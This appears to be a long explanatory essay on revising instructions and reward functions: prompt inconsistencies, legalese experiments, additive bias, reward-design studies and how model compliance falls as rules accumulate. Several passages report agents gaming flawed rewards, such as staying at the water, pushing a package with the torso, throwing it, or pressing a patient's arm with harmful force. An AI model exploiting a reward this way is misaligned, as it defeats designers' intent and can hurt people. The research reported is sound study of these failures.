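A patch can be correct on its own and still clash with a line the writer forgot to change. One prompt in the collection of Tafreshipour and colleagues told a model to write code "in chunks of 400 lines at a time". A developer changed the number to 150, but the last line of the prompt still read "Generate the next 400 lines". In another case, a developer added "Keep it short!" to a prompt that already said chapters should not be short. A third prompt originally told the model to buy some movies and label the action "BUY". The developer changed "buy" to "watch" in the instruction but kept the label, so a program that acts on the label might make a purchase.

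The researchers asked a language model to find suspicious changes, checked its 205 suggestions by hand, and confirmed 15 such inconsistencies, in about 1.2% of the revisions. Eight were contradictions between instructions, four were structural damage to the prompt, such as misplaced tags, and three were mismatches like the movie label. The count excludes any inconsistencies the model missed, so the true rate could be higher. The check also covered only conflicts within the text of the prompt. Two clauses that are consistent as written can still conflict in practice, as the ban on archiving unopened mail does with the demand for an empty inbox when some mail is still unopened.

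A late addition might also make the sentence it joins harder to read. Suppose the owner first writes "Messages must leave the inbox by six" and then remembers the unopened ones. The quickest repair is to insert a clause, which gives "Messages that I have opened must leave the inbox by six." Linguists call this center-embedding, because one clause sits in the middle of another. The sentence is still easy to read with one insertion, but with three or four, the reader has to hold the beginning in mind for a long time before reaching the main verb.

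Center-embedding is especially common in laws. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martinez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) tested whether repeated editing could be the cause, an idea they called the copy-and-edit hypothesis. Martinez explained in MIT News' *MIT study explains why laws are written in an incomprehensible style* that they thought it plausible that drafters start with something simple, think of more conditions later, and find it easiest to insert them into the existing sentences.

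The first experiment had 200 participants, all adult native English speakers in the United States, recruited through a website for paid studies and not chosen for any legal training. Each wrote four laws against crimes such as arson or drunk driving and four stories about someone who commits the crime. For two of each, the writer received every detail at the start. For the rest, the writer drafted a text from a simpler version of the crime, then received further details and had to revise the draft to include them.

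The laws were convoluted whether or not the writer had revised them. Center-embedding appeared in 48.1% of sentences in laws and 5.8% in stories, and revision made no statistically significant difference to either. Martinez and colleagues had recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a combined effect of genre and revision half as large as the one in their pilot study.

In a second experiment, 80 other people wrote laws and also described similar laws as a tour guide would to foreign visitors, without revising any of the texts. Center-embedding appeared in 54.6% of the sentences in the laws and 25.7% of those in the descriptions. The researchers conclude that people write laws in a convoluted way to signal authority, much as they put rhymes into a magic spell.

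Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, rejects that conclusion in Adams Drafting's *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*. He points out that a law regulates conduct and so has less freedom of style than a story. He thinks the participants more likely imitated the bloated legal prose they had seen all their lives. These objections concern the reason for the convoluted style and don't dispute the result about revision. He adds, though, that the hypothesis never matched his experience of contracts, in which lawyers who copy an old contract mostly keep its prose and make the changes they need.

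The experiment gives inbox owners good but narrow evidence: one round of additions did not noticeably tangle ordinary people's sentences, compared with what they wrote when they knew everything from the start. If an instruction has become hard to read after several patches, the cause may be the number of conditions or the owner's idea of how a rule should sound, rather than the order in which the conditions were added. The tour guide results suggest that it may help to write the instruction as an explanation for a newcomer, but this is a guess, because nobody in the experiment was writing for an agent.

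The experiment leaves most of the repair cycle untested. The participants never saw their law fail, and they didn't have to work out what was missing because the researchers gave them the extra details. They revised each text at most once, whereas the owner of the inbox is on version 5. The researchers measured sentence structure, but not whether revised laws were longer, contradicted themselves or had more loopholes than laws written in one go.

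### Adding when taking away would do

Sometimes it would be better to delete part of an instruction than to add another exception. Nearly all the trouble with the inbox comes from requiring it to be empty. The owner could drop that requirement and write, "Each evening, archive the newsletters and receipts that I have read." This is shorter than version 5 and gives the agent no reason to delete the mail, answer the landlord or hide a flight notice. But it leaves other mail in the inbox, so an owner who really wants an empty inbox would have to give that up.

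People often fail to think of solutions that take something away. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Gabrielle Adams and colleagues reported a series of experiments in which participants could solve a problem by adding something or taking something away. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (2024) describes one that used an unsteady Lego structure with a single block at a corner. Participants could reinforce the corner with more blocks, or remove the single block so that the part above rested on the layer below. Other tasks were closer to patching a prompt. *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* (Fischer, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that people also preferred to add when they edited text.

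Later work largely supports the finding. FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a successful replication by Fillon and colleagues in 2022. Their participants proposed 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for taking something away. The 2024 study found that the strength of the tendency varies across ages, cultures and tasks.

*Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) summarises two main explanations for why people tend to add rather than remove. One is that additions come to mind more easily, so people settle on one before they consider a deletion. Evidence for this is that people remove things more often when the instructions remind them that they may. The other is that people regard "more" as better and give less credit for removing things.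 If the first explanation is right, an owner who asks "which clause could I delete?" before writing a new one may already have overcome much of the problem.

This bias can't account for all the additions in prompts and rule files. In the experiments, either adding or removing something would work. But when an owner has left out something they want, deleting text can't supply it, so they have to add a clause or rewrite an old one. Deletion can also bring back a failure that an earlier clause had stopped. A developer who adds four instructions for every one they remove may be overlooking deletions, but may also be supplying what was missing and leaving alone what seems to work. The counts from GitHub can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody checked how many of the additions had a simpler alternative.

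Language models seem to share the bias toward adding, which matters because people use them to write rules. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 71 of the 99 respondents said they have an AI generate rules and then refine the result. Uhler and colleagues asked people and two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to make a pattern symmetrical and to change a written summary. People and models both added more often than they subtracted, and the models did so to a greater degree. People subtracted more when subtracting took fewer steps. GPT-4 added more in that situation, while GPT-4o behaved like people in the summary task.

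The researchers also varied the verb in the request. In the summary task, both models added more when the verb sounded positive than when it was neutral. People showed this effect in the second study but not the first. Newer models have replaced both models, and a summary isn't a rule file, so current models may behave differently. But an owner who asks a model to "improve" an instruction should perhaps expect a longer one, and could instead ask it to look for clauses to remove.

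## Patching a reward function by trial and error

Someone who specifies a goal as a reward function patches it by changing numbers. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on a reward function, and specialists usually design that function by trial and error, retraining the agent after each change. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function this way. The researchers then watched 30 people do the same on a task small enough to work out exactly which behavior each function rewarded.

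### Thirty experts and four numbers

All 30 participants had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Their task was to keep an agent fed in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another.

Each run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

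Participants expressed this aim by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the numbers that one participant, P25, chose next to a plain version that rewards only what the task asks for.

| Situation | P25's reward per step | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fed, thirsty | −0.35 | 1 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1.0 | 1 |

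Every available learning algorithm could have learned from the plain version, but 97% of the participants wrote a more elaborate one, with rewards or penalties for thirst as well as hunger. Designers often add such hints to speed up learning, but the hints also change the goal unless the designer is careful.

Participants tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions in an hour, and could also change the learning algorithm and its settings. They talked aloud as they worked. Before changing a number, about half named an error they thought they had spotted, so at least some of their revisions were patches. Other revisions were closer to guesses. One participant set three of the values by how bad each situation seemed and gave the fourth "some arbitrary small value".

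Booth and colleagues then computed the best possible behaviour under each submitted function and checked whether it kept the agent as well fed as the plain version would. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 functions (83%) passed. With food and water as far apart as possible, 14 (47%) did. The learning algorithm did not cause these failures, because even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing. The first 12 participants struggled on a larger grid, so the researchers shrank it for the other 18, but eight of those 18 still wrote functions that failed when food and water were farthest apart.

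### Why the agent stays at the water

Under P25's function, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking indefinitely. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the agent has just drunk and the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance in the smaller grid. If the agent stays and keeps drinking, it remains hungry but not thirsty and earns 0.3 per step. Now suppose it sets out for the food and is lucky enough not to become thirsty on the way.

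| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty, 10 steps on average | 10 | 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1.0 = −9 |
| **Whole trip** | **28** | **2.35** |
| **Staying at the water instead** | **28** | **28 × 0.3 = 8.4** |

Staying earns more than three times as much, and most trips would go worse than this one. The agent has about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty. If it does become thirsty, it has to turn back without eating.

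When the food is only three steps away, a lucky trip takes 16 steps and earns 6.55, while staying earns 4.8. A designer who tests with food nearby may therefore see nothing wrong. Booth and colleagues describe a clear case in which another participant, P23, wrote the function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], in the same order as the table. It worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but when they were far apart the agent earned the most reward by staying hungry and not thirsty.

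A designer who sees P25's agent drinking all day would probably lower the 0.3 to 0, but the agent would still stay by the water. Staying would earn 0, while a lucky trip would earn 8.65 − 9 = −0.35 because the walk back loses so much reward. P25 presumably included the −1.0 penalty to keep the agent from being hungry and thirsty at once, and the surest way to avoid that is never to leave the water. The designer would therefore have to remove the penalty too. Under the plain version, which has neither number, staying earns 0 and a lucky trip earns 10.

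P25 had chosen the numbers by ranking the four situations. Being fed and not thirsty was best, so it got 1, and being hungry and thirsty was worst, so it got −1. P25 also thought being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger, which explains the 0.3. This is reasonable as a judgement about single moments, since an agent must quench its thirst before it can eat. But the agent adds up its rewards over time, and a small reward that it can collect at every step may be worth more than a large one that takes many steps to reach.

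Of the 30 experts, 83% talked about how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this way of thinking the main reason the functions failed. Knowing about the problem did not always prevent it. P23's function still gives 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, even though P23 remarked that a positive reward for that situation was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food.

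### Better versions that people discarded

Trial and error can also lead a designer to reject a good function. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that passed the easy test. They retrained agents on every function these participants had tried, using three standard learning algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded function did much better than the submitted one under at least one algorithm.

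In the most striking example, a participant discarded the reward function [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With one of the algorithms, agents trained on the discarded function were fed for about 138,000 steps over 5,000 runs, while agents trained on the submitted one were fed for about 1,000.

The figure of 15 out of 22 may overstate the problem. "Much better" meant at least 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 runs, or four per run, and a discarded version had to meet that threshold under only one of the three algorithms. But a larger experiment without human participants supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, then changed how heavily the agent discounted later rewards and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was just 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

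When an agent does badly in a trial, its designer may change the reward function even though the problem is in the training settings. The owner of an inbox has a similar diagnosis problem when an agent ignores a complete instruction. Designers can at least keep their old reward functions and test them again after changing the algorithm.

### What lay people do

These participants were experts, so a lack of training doesn't explain their mistakes. There is less evidence about lay people. Booth and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Knox and Stone in which non-experts who taught an agent by giving it feedback also judged each moment by itself. The novices that Rani and colleagues studied got about half of their reward functions wrong, a rate similar to that of the experts in the distant case here, but the tasks were too different for a meaningful comparison.

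Even experts find it hard to spot a bad reward function by reading it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) gave 11 practitioners the same food-and-water task. The practitioners saw pairs of reward functions, written by Booth's participants or rescaled from theirs, and were asked which one better matched a domain expert's ranking of 12 sample runs. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One complained that "it is very hard to just look at the reward function and guess".

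Their success rate rose to 93% when the researchers added a score for how well each function agreed with the ranking, and to 95% with both the score and a chart. The score is based on whether the reward function and the person prefer the same run in every possible pair. If there are no ties, it is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that crashes one time in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would prefer the parked car. These four options form six pairs, and the person and the function agree on five and disagree on one, so their agreement score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

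The same kind of comparison would expose P25's mistake without any training. The function gives 2.35 to the trip to distant food and 8.4 to a stay at the water, so P25 would only have to compare the two. However, someone has to think of putting the food far away and then rank the sample runs, and the study did not count the time the ranking takes.

### Treating a reward function as evidence

Most of Booth's participants wrote numbers that worked in the easy layout, but many of those numbers failed elsewhere. One response, proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), is for the agent to treat a reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, not as the goal itself. The method assumes that designers tend to choose numbers that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so the agent can work backwards from the numbers and those situations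 to what the designer might have wanted.

One example is a robot that has to reach a target over terrain made of dirt and grass. Its designer wants it to arrive quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests it only on maps with dirt and grass, and never thinks about lava.

To put this in a formula, let φ be a list of counts that describes a route, such as the number of steps on dirt, on grass and on lava. Let w be a list of weights, one for each count. The reward for a route is w·φ, which means multiplying each count by its weight and adding up the results. The designer writes down weights w̃ with a training map M̃ in mind, and φ̃ is the list of average counts when the robot follows w̃ on that map. The probability that the designer really wanted the weights w is then

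P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is how plausible the weights w seemed beforehand. w·φ̃ is how well the robot's behaviour on the training map would score if w captured what the designer really wanted, so weights that give that behaviour a high score become more likely. β is how competent the robot assumes its designer to be, and at β = 0 it learns nothing from what the designer wrote. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function the designer could have written. Without it, weights that give everything a high score would look like good explanations.

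The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). Any weight that w gives to lava is multiplied by zero, so the designer's numbers leave the robot exactly as uncertain about lava as it was before. They do carry information about grass, because a different weight for grass could have led to a different route. The robot can therefore separate the preferences the designer has tested from those that only look settled because the designer gave them a number.

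To decide what to do about lava, the robot designed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues samples plausible reward weights and chooses the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample. Some of these weights penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it. A robot that uses only the designer's original weights may go straight through the lava, because those weights include no penalty for it.

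The researchers tested this in simulation, on maps with 5% lava. In the simplest version, their robot avoided the lava much more reliably than the literal one. When two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, it coped by heading for a target that both recognised. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to sort the ground into known types, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes.

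A robot that avoids whatever its designer never considered will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold, in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. An e-mail agent built this way might leave an unfamiliar flight notice in the inbox, as the owner would want, but it would also leave every new kind of advertisement there. The researchers think the agent should use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer.

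Booth's results partly support the method. Of the 30 experts, 25 wrote a function that worked with food nearby, so an agent that treated it as evidence about nearby food would have learned something true. The other five got even this easy case wrong, and an agent that assumed they were competent would have drawn false conclusions from their numbers. The formula also assumes that designers' mistakes are more or less random, but most of the experts made the same mistake of ranking single moments. Booth and colleagues suggest building such systematic errors into the inference.

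### A separate reward function for each environment

A designer who wants a single function to work everywhere often finds that a change which fixes one environment breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate function for each environment. The computer then looks for weights that would explain all of them. It uses nearly the same formula as inverse reward design, but multiplies the evidence from the separate functions:

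P(w | all the functions) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × P(w̃₂ | w, M₂) × …

Weights that fit the first environment but fit the second very poorly get a low probability. The designer no longer has to reconcile the patches, because the inference does it.

This work also provides some of the best evidence about lay people, since the participants were workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and did not need expertise in robotics. In the first study, 30 people set the weights for different kinds of ground on five small maps. In the second, 60 people tuned a robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. They moved sliders and watched how the robot's path changed. Everyone did the task both with a separate reward function for each environment and with a single one for all of them.

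Designing separate functions took 51.4% less time on average than designing a single one. The resulting behaviour also had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Regret is the true reward an agent misses compared with the best possible behaviour. In the first study, participants gave the separate method an average ease rating of 5.49, compared with 2.35 for the single function.

In further experiments with other crowd workers, separate functions helped most when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of ground. When every map contained all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem, and the two methods did about equally well. They were also about equal when each map had only two kinds, because the trade-off was then easy with either method. The saving in time was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

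The participants had a large advantage over the owner of an inbox. Ratner and colleagues showed them the path the robot should take and gave them sliders for the relevant attributes, so they only had to find weights that produced that path, without working out what they wanted. The study shows that lay people can tune weights towards a visible target, but it doesn't show that they would notice a missing slider.

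### Choosing the next test

A designer with many environments to choose from also has to decide which one to look at next. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method in which the computer proposes the next environment. According to He and Dragan, designers of many systems never finish testing and revising the reward function, because unforeseen cases keep arising. Their method finds some of these cases earlier, during the design stage.

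The computer again uses inverse reward design to track which weights the designer might want. For each candidate environment, it estimates how much the designer's next answer would reduce its uncertainty, and it proposes the environment with the largest expected reduction. The useful environments are those where the plausible weights lead to different behaviour. In the food-and-water grid, a layout with distant food would be a natural candidate, because reward functions that lead to similar behaviour when food is near would lead to different behaviour there.

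He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. With simulated designers, their method led to better driving in new environments than picking roads at random or picking the most crowded ones. They then asked 14 robotics experts from their university to design rewards over four rounds. They counted instances of seven kinds of bad driving, including collisions and leaving the road, and found the fewest when their method had chosen the test environments.

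Some of the most useful tests looked easy. In one, just two other cars on the road were enough to make the car crash. In others, the car narrowly missed an obstacle. The experts disliked these near misses, but a search for rule violations would have overlooked them because none of the seven rules prohibited them.

Choosing the tests deliberately makes each one more likely to reveal a gap, as with the made-up flight notices for an inbox. But the computer can only propose environments that its simulator can produce. All three methods also estimate weights for a given list of attributes, and a theorem on omitted attributes shows how much harm an agent can do when the list lacks something that matters. In He and Dragan's method, the designer can add an attribute later and all the earlier answers are then reinterpreted, but the designer still has to notice that the attribute is missing.

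### Language models that write and revise rewards

Language models can now write a reward function as code and revise it after each round of training. The best-known early system, Eureka, used GPT-4 to do this from a task description and training statistics. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) reports that Eureka's reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

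Other systems let a person comment on the result. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Text2Reward, in which users without expertise watch the trained agent and say in ordinary language what it did badly, and the model then rewrites the code. *REvolve* (2024) combines such comments with people's preferences between behaviours. A person could tell a system like this "it never leaves the water" without knowing which number to change.

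The model still has to work out which incentive caused a failure. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, a 2026 paper, points out that in earlier systems the model had to infer this by itself, and adds direct measurements to help. In P25's case, a model that attributed the failure only to the 0.3 would have made the same inadequate patch as a person.

In most newer systems, a model also takes over the watching and commenting. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, split a person's written instruction into steps and have a model that can interpret images judge how well the trained agent carries out each one. In one test, the instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The simulated humanoid pushed the package there by leaning on it with its torso. This counted as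 a success, but the model detected that the humanoid's hands were barely touching the package.

The patch that followed resembled a condition in a written instruction. The model multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the smaller of two numbers, one for each hand's contact with the package. If either hand leaves the package, the smaller number is zero and the agent earns nothing for moving it. In later rounds, a score for how closely the behaviour followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

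On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, this system scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for human-written reward functions. It completed slightly fewer tasks than Eureka, whose humanoid sometimes threw the package to its target. A language model assigned the scores for following instructions, so they don't directly measure what people would think of the behaviour.

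*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that Booth's participants had with discarded versions. The system stores every reward function it has tried, along with the resulting behaviour and a note on what went wrong. When a patch makes things worse, it can go back to an earlier version and try a different change. Human raters preferred its results in 51% to 63% of comparisons with other methods, a modest advantage.

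*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published methods on simulated robots and found that later rounds of revision helped less and less. The researchers think this is because, after the first few rounds, models mostly adjust the weights of existing terms and seldom change the structure of the reward function. They also tested 30 refinements of these methods, and only four clearly helped.

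Agents with high scores could also behave badly. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and rated how natural their behaviour looked. On walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 agents earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The researchers note that a task description usually states the goal but leaves out much of how to achieve it.

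A model that judges videos can miss such things because force is hard to see. In the same study, the model also graded clips in which the camera angle hid the result, which the researchers discovered only when people looked at the clips. But few of these systems have a person look at the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists 12 methods with a feedback loop. In the versions its researchers implemented, only Text2Reward relies on a human judge. Two others originally used people, but the researchers implemented automated variants.

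Lay people have had little part in the newest work. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), participants judged videos of agents trained on model-written rewards but were not asked to revise the rewards. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) suggests that its method could lead to an interactive tool for people outside the field to design and revise rewards.

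## How added clauses change what the agent does

Booth and colleagues calculated the best behaviour for reward functions, but a person who patches a written instruction can't do this for the new version. Instead, that person has to watch whether the agent follows the new clause and still follows the old ones.

### One new clause

A single clear rule can change what an agent does in almost every trial. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol, on software whose existing code always did the opposite of what the researchers wanted, for example in how it formatted ID numbers. Without guidance, none of 60 trials produced working code in the wanted style. With a written rule, 59 did. With a code example instead of a rule, only 38 did, because Sonnet 4.6 never followed the example for ID numbers.

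*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports a similar result from a software team's daily work. The team added rules against mistakes its agents had made, and saw none of those mistakes again in 11 recorded sessions. Precise rules worked better than broad ones. But a mistake that was already rare might not have recurred in 11 sessions even without a rule.

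People usually write a patch because they dislike what the agent does by default, but agents follow rules that oppose their defaults less reliably. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, many of them adapted from real projects. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules overall, but all 12 did worse on rules that opposed their default behaviour, following only 66.1% to 78.6% of them. Another language model helped to judge most of the results, so the gap is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

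### Many clauses at once

Yang and colleagues tested how well models meet each requirement as a prompt states more of them. They wrote prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 of the 20 requirements for a task. The models met 98.7% of requirements that were stated alone. With 19 together, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%, so GPT-4o broke about three of the 19 in a typical answer. The drop was uneven, with compliance falling by more than five percentage points for 37.5% of the requirements.

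Some of these losses occurred because satisfying one requirement made it harder or impossible to satisfy another. For example, a request for product descriptions that are easy to skim conflicted with other formatting requirements. Other losses seemed to occur because the model overlooked a requirement it could have met along with the rest. GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3 points, although nothing in the prompt obviously conflicted with it. Yang and colleagues attribute such cases to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions.

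In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, the closest repetition with newer models, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) randomly combined up to 20 instructions, such as "use no question marks" or "write at least 150 words", and checked the answers with short programs. The table shows the share of instructions each model followed when giving advice.

| Instructions in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
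|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| 16 | 62% | 54% | 26% |
| 20 | 60% | 43% | 20% |

The fall is steeper than in Yang's experiment, partly because random combinations include impossible ones, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words". Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 pairs of their 22 instructions and found 15 that no answer could satisfy. Avoiding all 15 conflicts requires dropping four instructions, so even a perfect model could follow only 18 of the 22, or about 82%. Impossible pairs therefore explain a little under half of Sonnet's shortfall at 20 instructions.

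Sonnet also failed on 26 pairs that it could have satisfied. It never managed both to write exactly five bullet points and to include a section on its assumptions, though it reliably did each alone. But conflicting pairs can't explain the whole decline, because GPT-5-mini had the fewest of them and still declined the most.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, excluded impossible combinations from the main test and still found a steep decline across 15 models. With k instructions in the prompt, the average share that a model followed was close to

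72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1).

Each additional instruction lowered the models' chance of following any given instruction by about 8%. With eight instructions, the models followed 41% of them, and they followed all eight in only 5.7% of answers. These rates are low because many of the instructions were awkward, such as avoiding a letter of the alphabet. Failures on different instructions were almost unrelated, which suggests that the number of instructions caused them, rather than conflicts between particular ones. If so, when an agent starts to neglect old clauses, its owner may not find a single new clause that caused the problem.

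GPT-5.5, the strongest model in that test, followed every instruction in more than half of its answers until the number of instructions reached seven. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 simple rules. By 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed them all. This can happen even if a model follows most of the rules in each answer. A model that followed each rule independently 95% of the time would follow all 80 in only 1.7% of its answers. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may be able to follow more rules at once.

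In these experiments the model received all its instructions at once, whereas an owner adds patches over weeks. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises a benchmark closer to that situation, SEQUOR, in which models had to follow constraints over 50 turns of conversation. Accuracy fell by more than 38% when several constraints applied from the start and by more than 40% when they were added one after another, so adding them in stages seems to have been only slightly worse. In an earlier benchmark that Kutomanov describes, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The models had evidently overlooked instructions scattered through the conversation, so an owner who has patched an agent by chat may improve its compliance just by collecting the patches in one list.

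### Choosing which requirements to leave out

If every clause weakens the others, it may help to delete the ones the model would satisfy anyway. Yang and colleagues built an optimiser that looks for them. It represents a prompt as a list of switches r = (r₁, …, rₙ), where each switch is 1 if the prompt states that requirement and 0 if it doesn't. It then searches for

r* = the r that maximises f(r),

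where f(r) is the model's average compliance with all the requirements, including those the prompt leaves out. A requirement that the model meets unprompted can therefore be switched off at no cost, and the model may follow the remaining ones better.

Twenty requirements allow more than a million combinations, but the optimiser could try only nine prompts. It used a standard statistical method that proposes combinations similar to those that have already scored well. On Llama 3.3, it raised average compliance by 3.8 percentage points over prompts that stated 19 requirements, and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

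A second optimiser, which had a language model rewrite the prompt, did better still, gaining 5.8 points. It put requirements in a more logical order, merged related ones and sometimes dropped some. Both methods relied on automatic checks for every requirement. Two general-purpose optimisers without those checks gave inconsistent results, and one quadrupled the length of the travel prompts without improving them.

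Rewriting a prompt may help strong models less. Anand and Chattaraj had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite prompts by grouping and merging the instructions, without removing any, and stating which take priority in a conflict. This raised compliance by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini, but made no clear difference for Sonnet itself. They suggest that a strong model already organises the instructions as it reads them. Nobody seems to have repeated Yang's test, which left requirements out of the prompt, on a strong 2026 model.

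The inbox owner can try a crude version by deleting one clause and watching for the old failure to return. Without automatic checks, they would have to review the agent's work themselves, and a clause about flight notices could seem unnecessary for months.

### Whether a longer file weakens a clause

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) seems to contradict these results. Claude Code worked on software projects in 1,650 sessions, most of them with a rule that every new or changed function must begin with a certain comment. McMillan varied the rest of the rule file and counted how many functions had the comment.

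| What varied | Versions compared | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five places from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in another file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A further analysis found evidence against an effect of length or contradiction. For position and number of files, the data rule out only effects larger than about six points.

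McMillan's results are compatible with Yang's because the two experiments measured different things. Yang and colleagues scored every requirement, and a single answer had to meet them all. McMillan scored one trivial rule, and the rest of the file was typical project information, much of it probably irrelevant to how a function should begin. McMillan's experiment therefore suggests that extra text does little to stop an agent from following an easy rule, but it can't show how well an agent follows 500 lines of demanding rules.

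In the test of contradictory instructions, the other file prohibited comments inside functions, so the agent broke that prohibition each time it added the required comment. It did this in 64.1% of functions, but McMillan didn't score compliance with the prohibition, so the result doesn't count these violations.

The task affected compliance more than the file did, with rates ranging from 45.1% on one task to 84.4% on another. Within a session, each additional function was associated with 5.6% lower odds of compliance on average, but the decline was irregular and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. An owner who tests a new clause on a short job may therefore overestimate how reliably the agent will follow it.

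### Whether rule files help coding agents

Researchers disagree about whether rule files improve an agent's work. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could be chance. Files written by a language model lowered it slightly, which could also be chance, and raised the cost by 20% or more.

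The agents did follow the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for the extra cost. By contrast, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that with a rule file, the median task took 28.6% less time and the agent's median output was 16.6% shorter.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested whether rule files help in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a rule file and 55.6% with one, while Codex's success rate fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. The experiment had only 17 tasks and would probably have missed a modest effect. Khatri also examined runs that nearly succeeded and found that the agents lacked programming skill, such as the ability to choose the right design, rather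 than facts that a file could supply.

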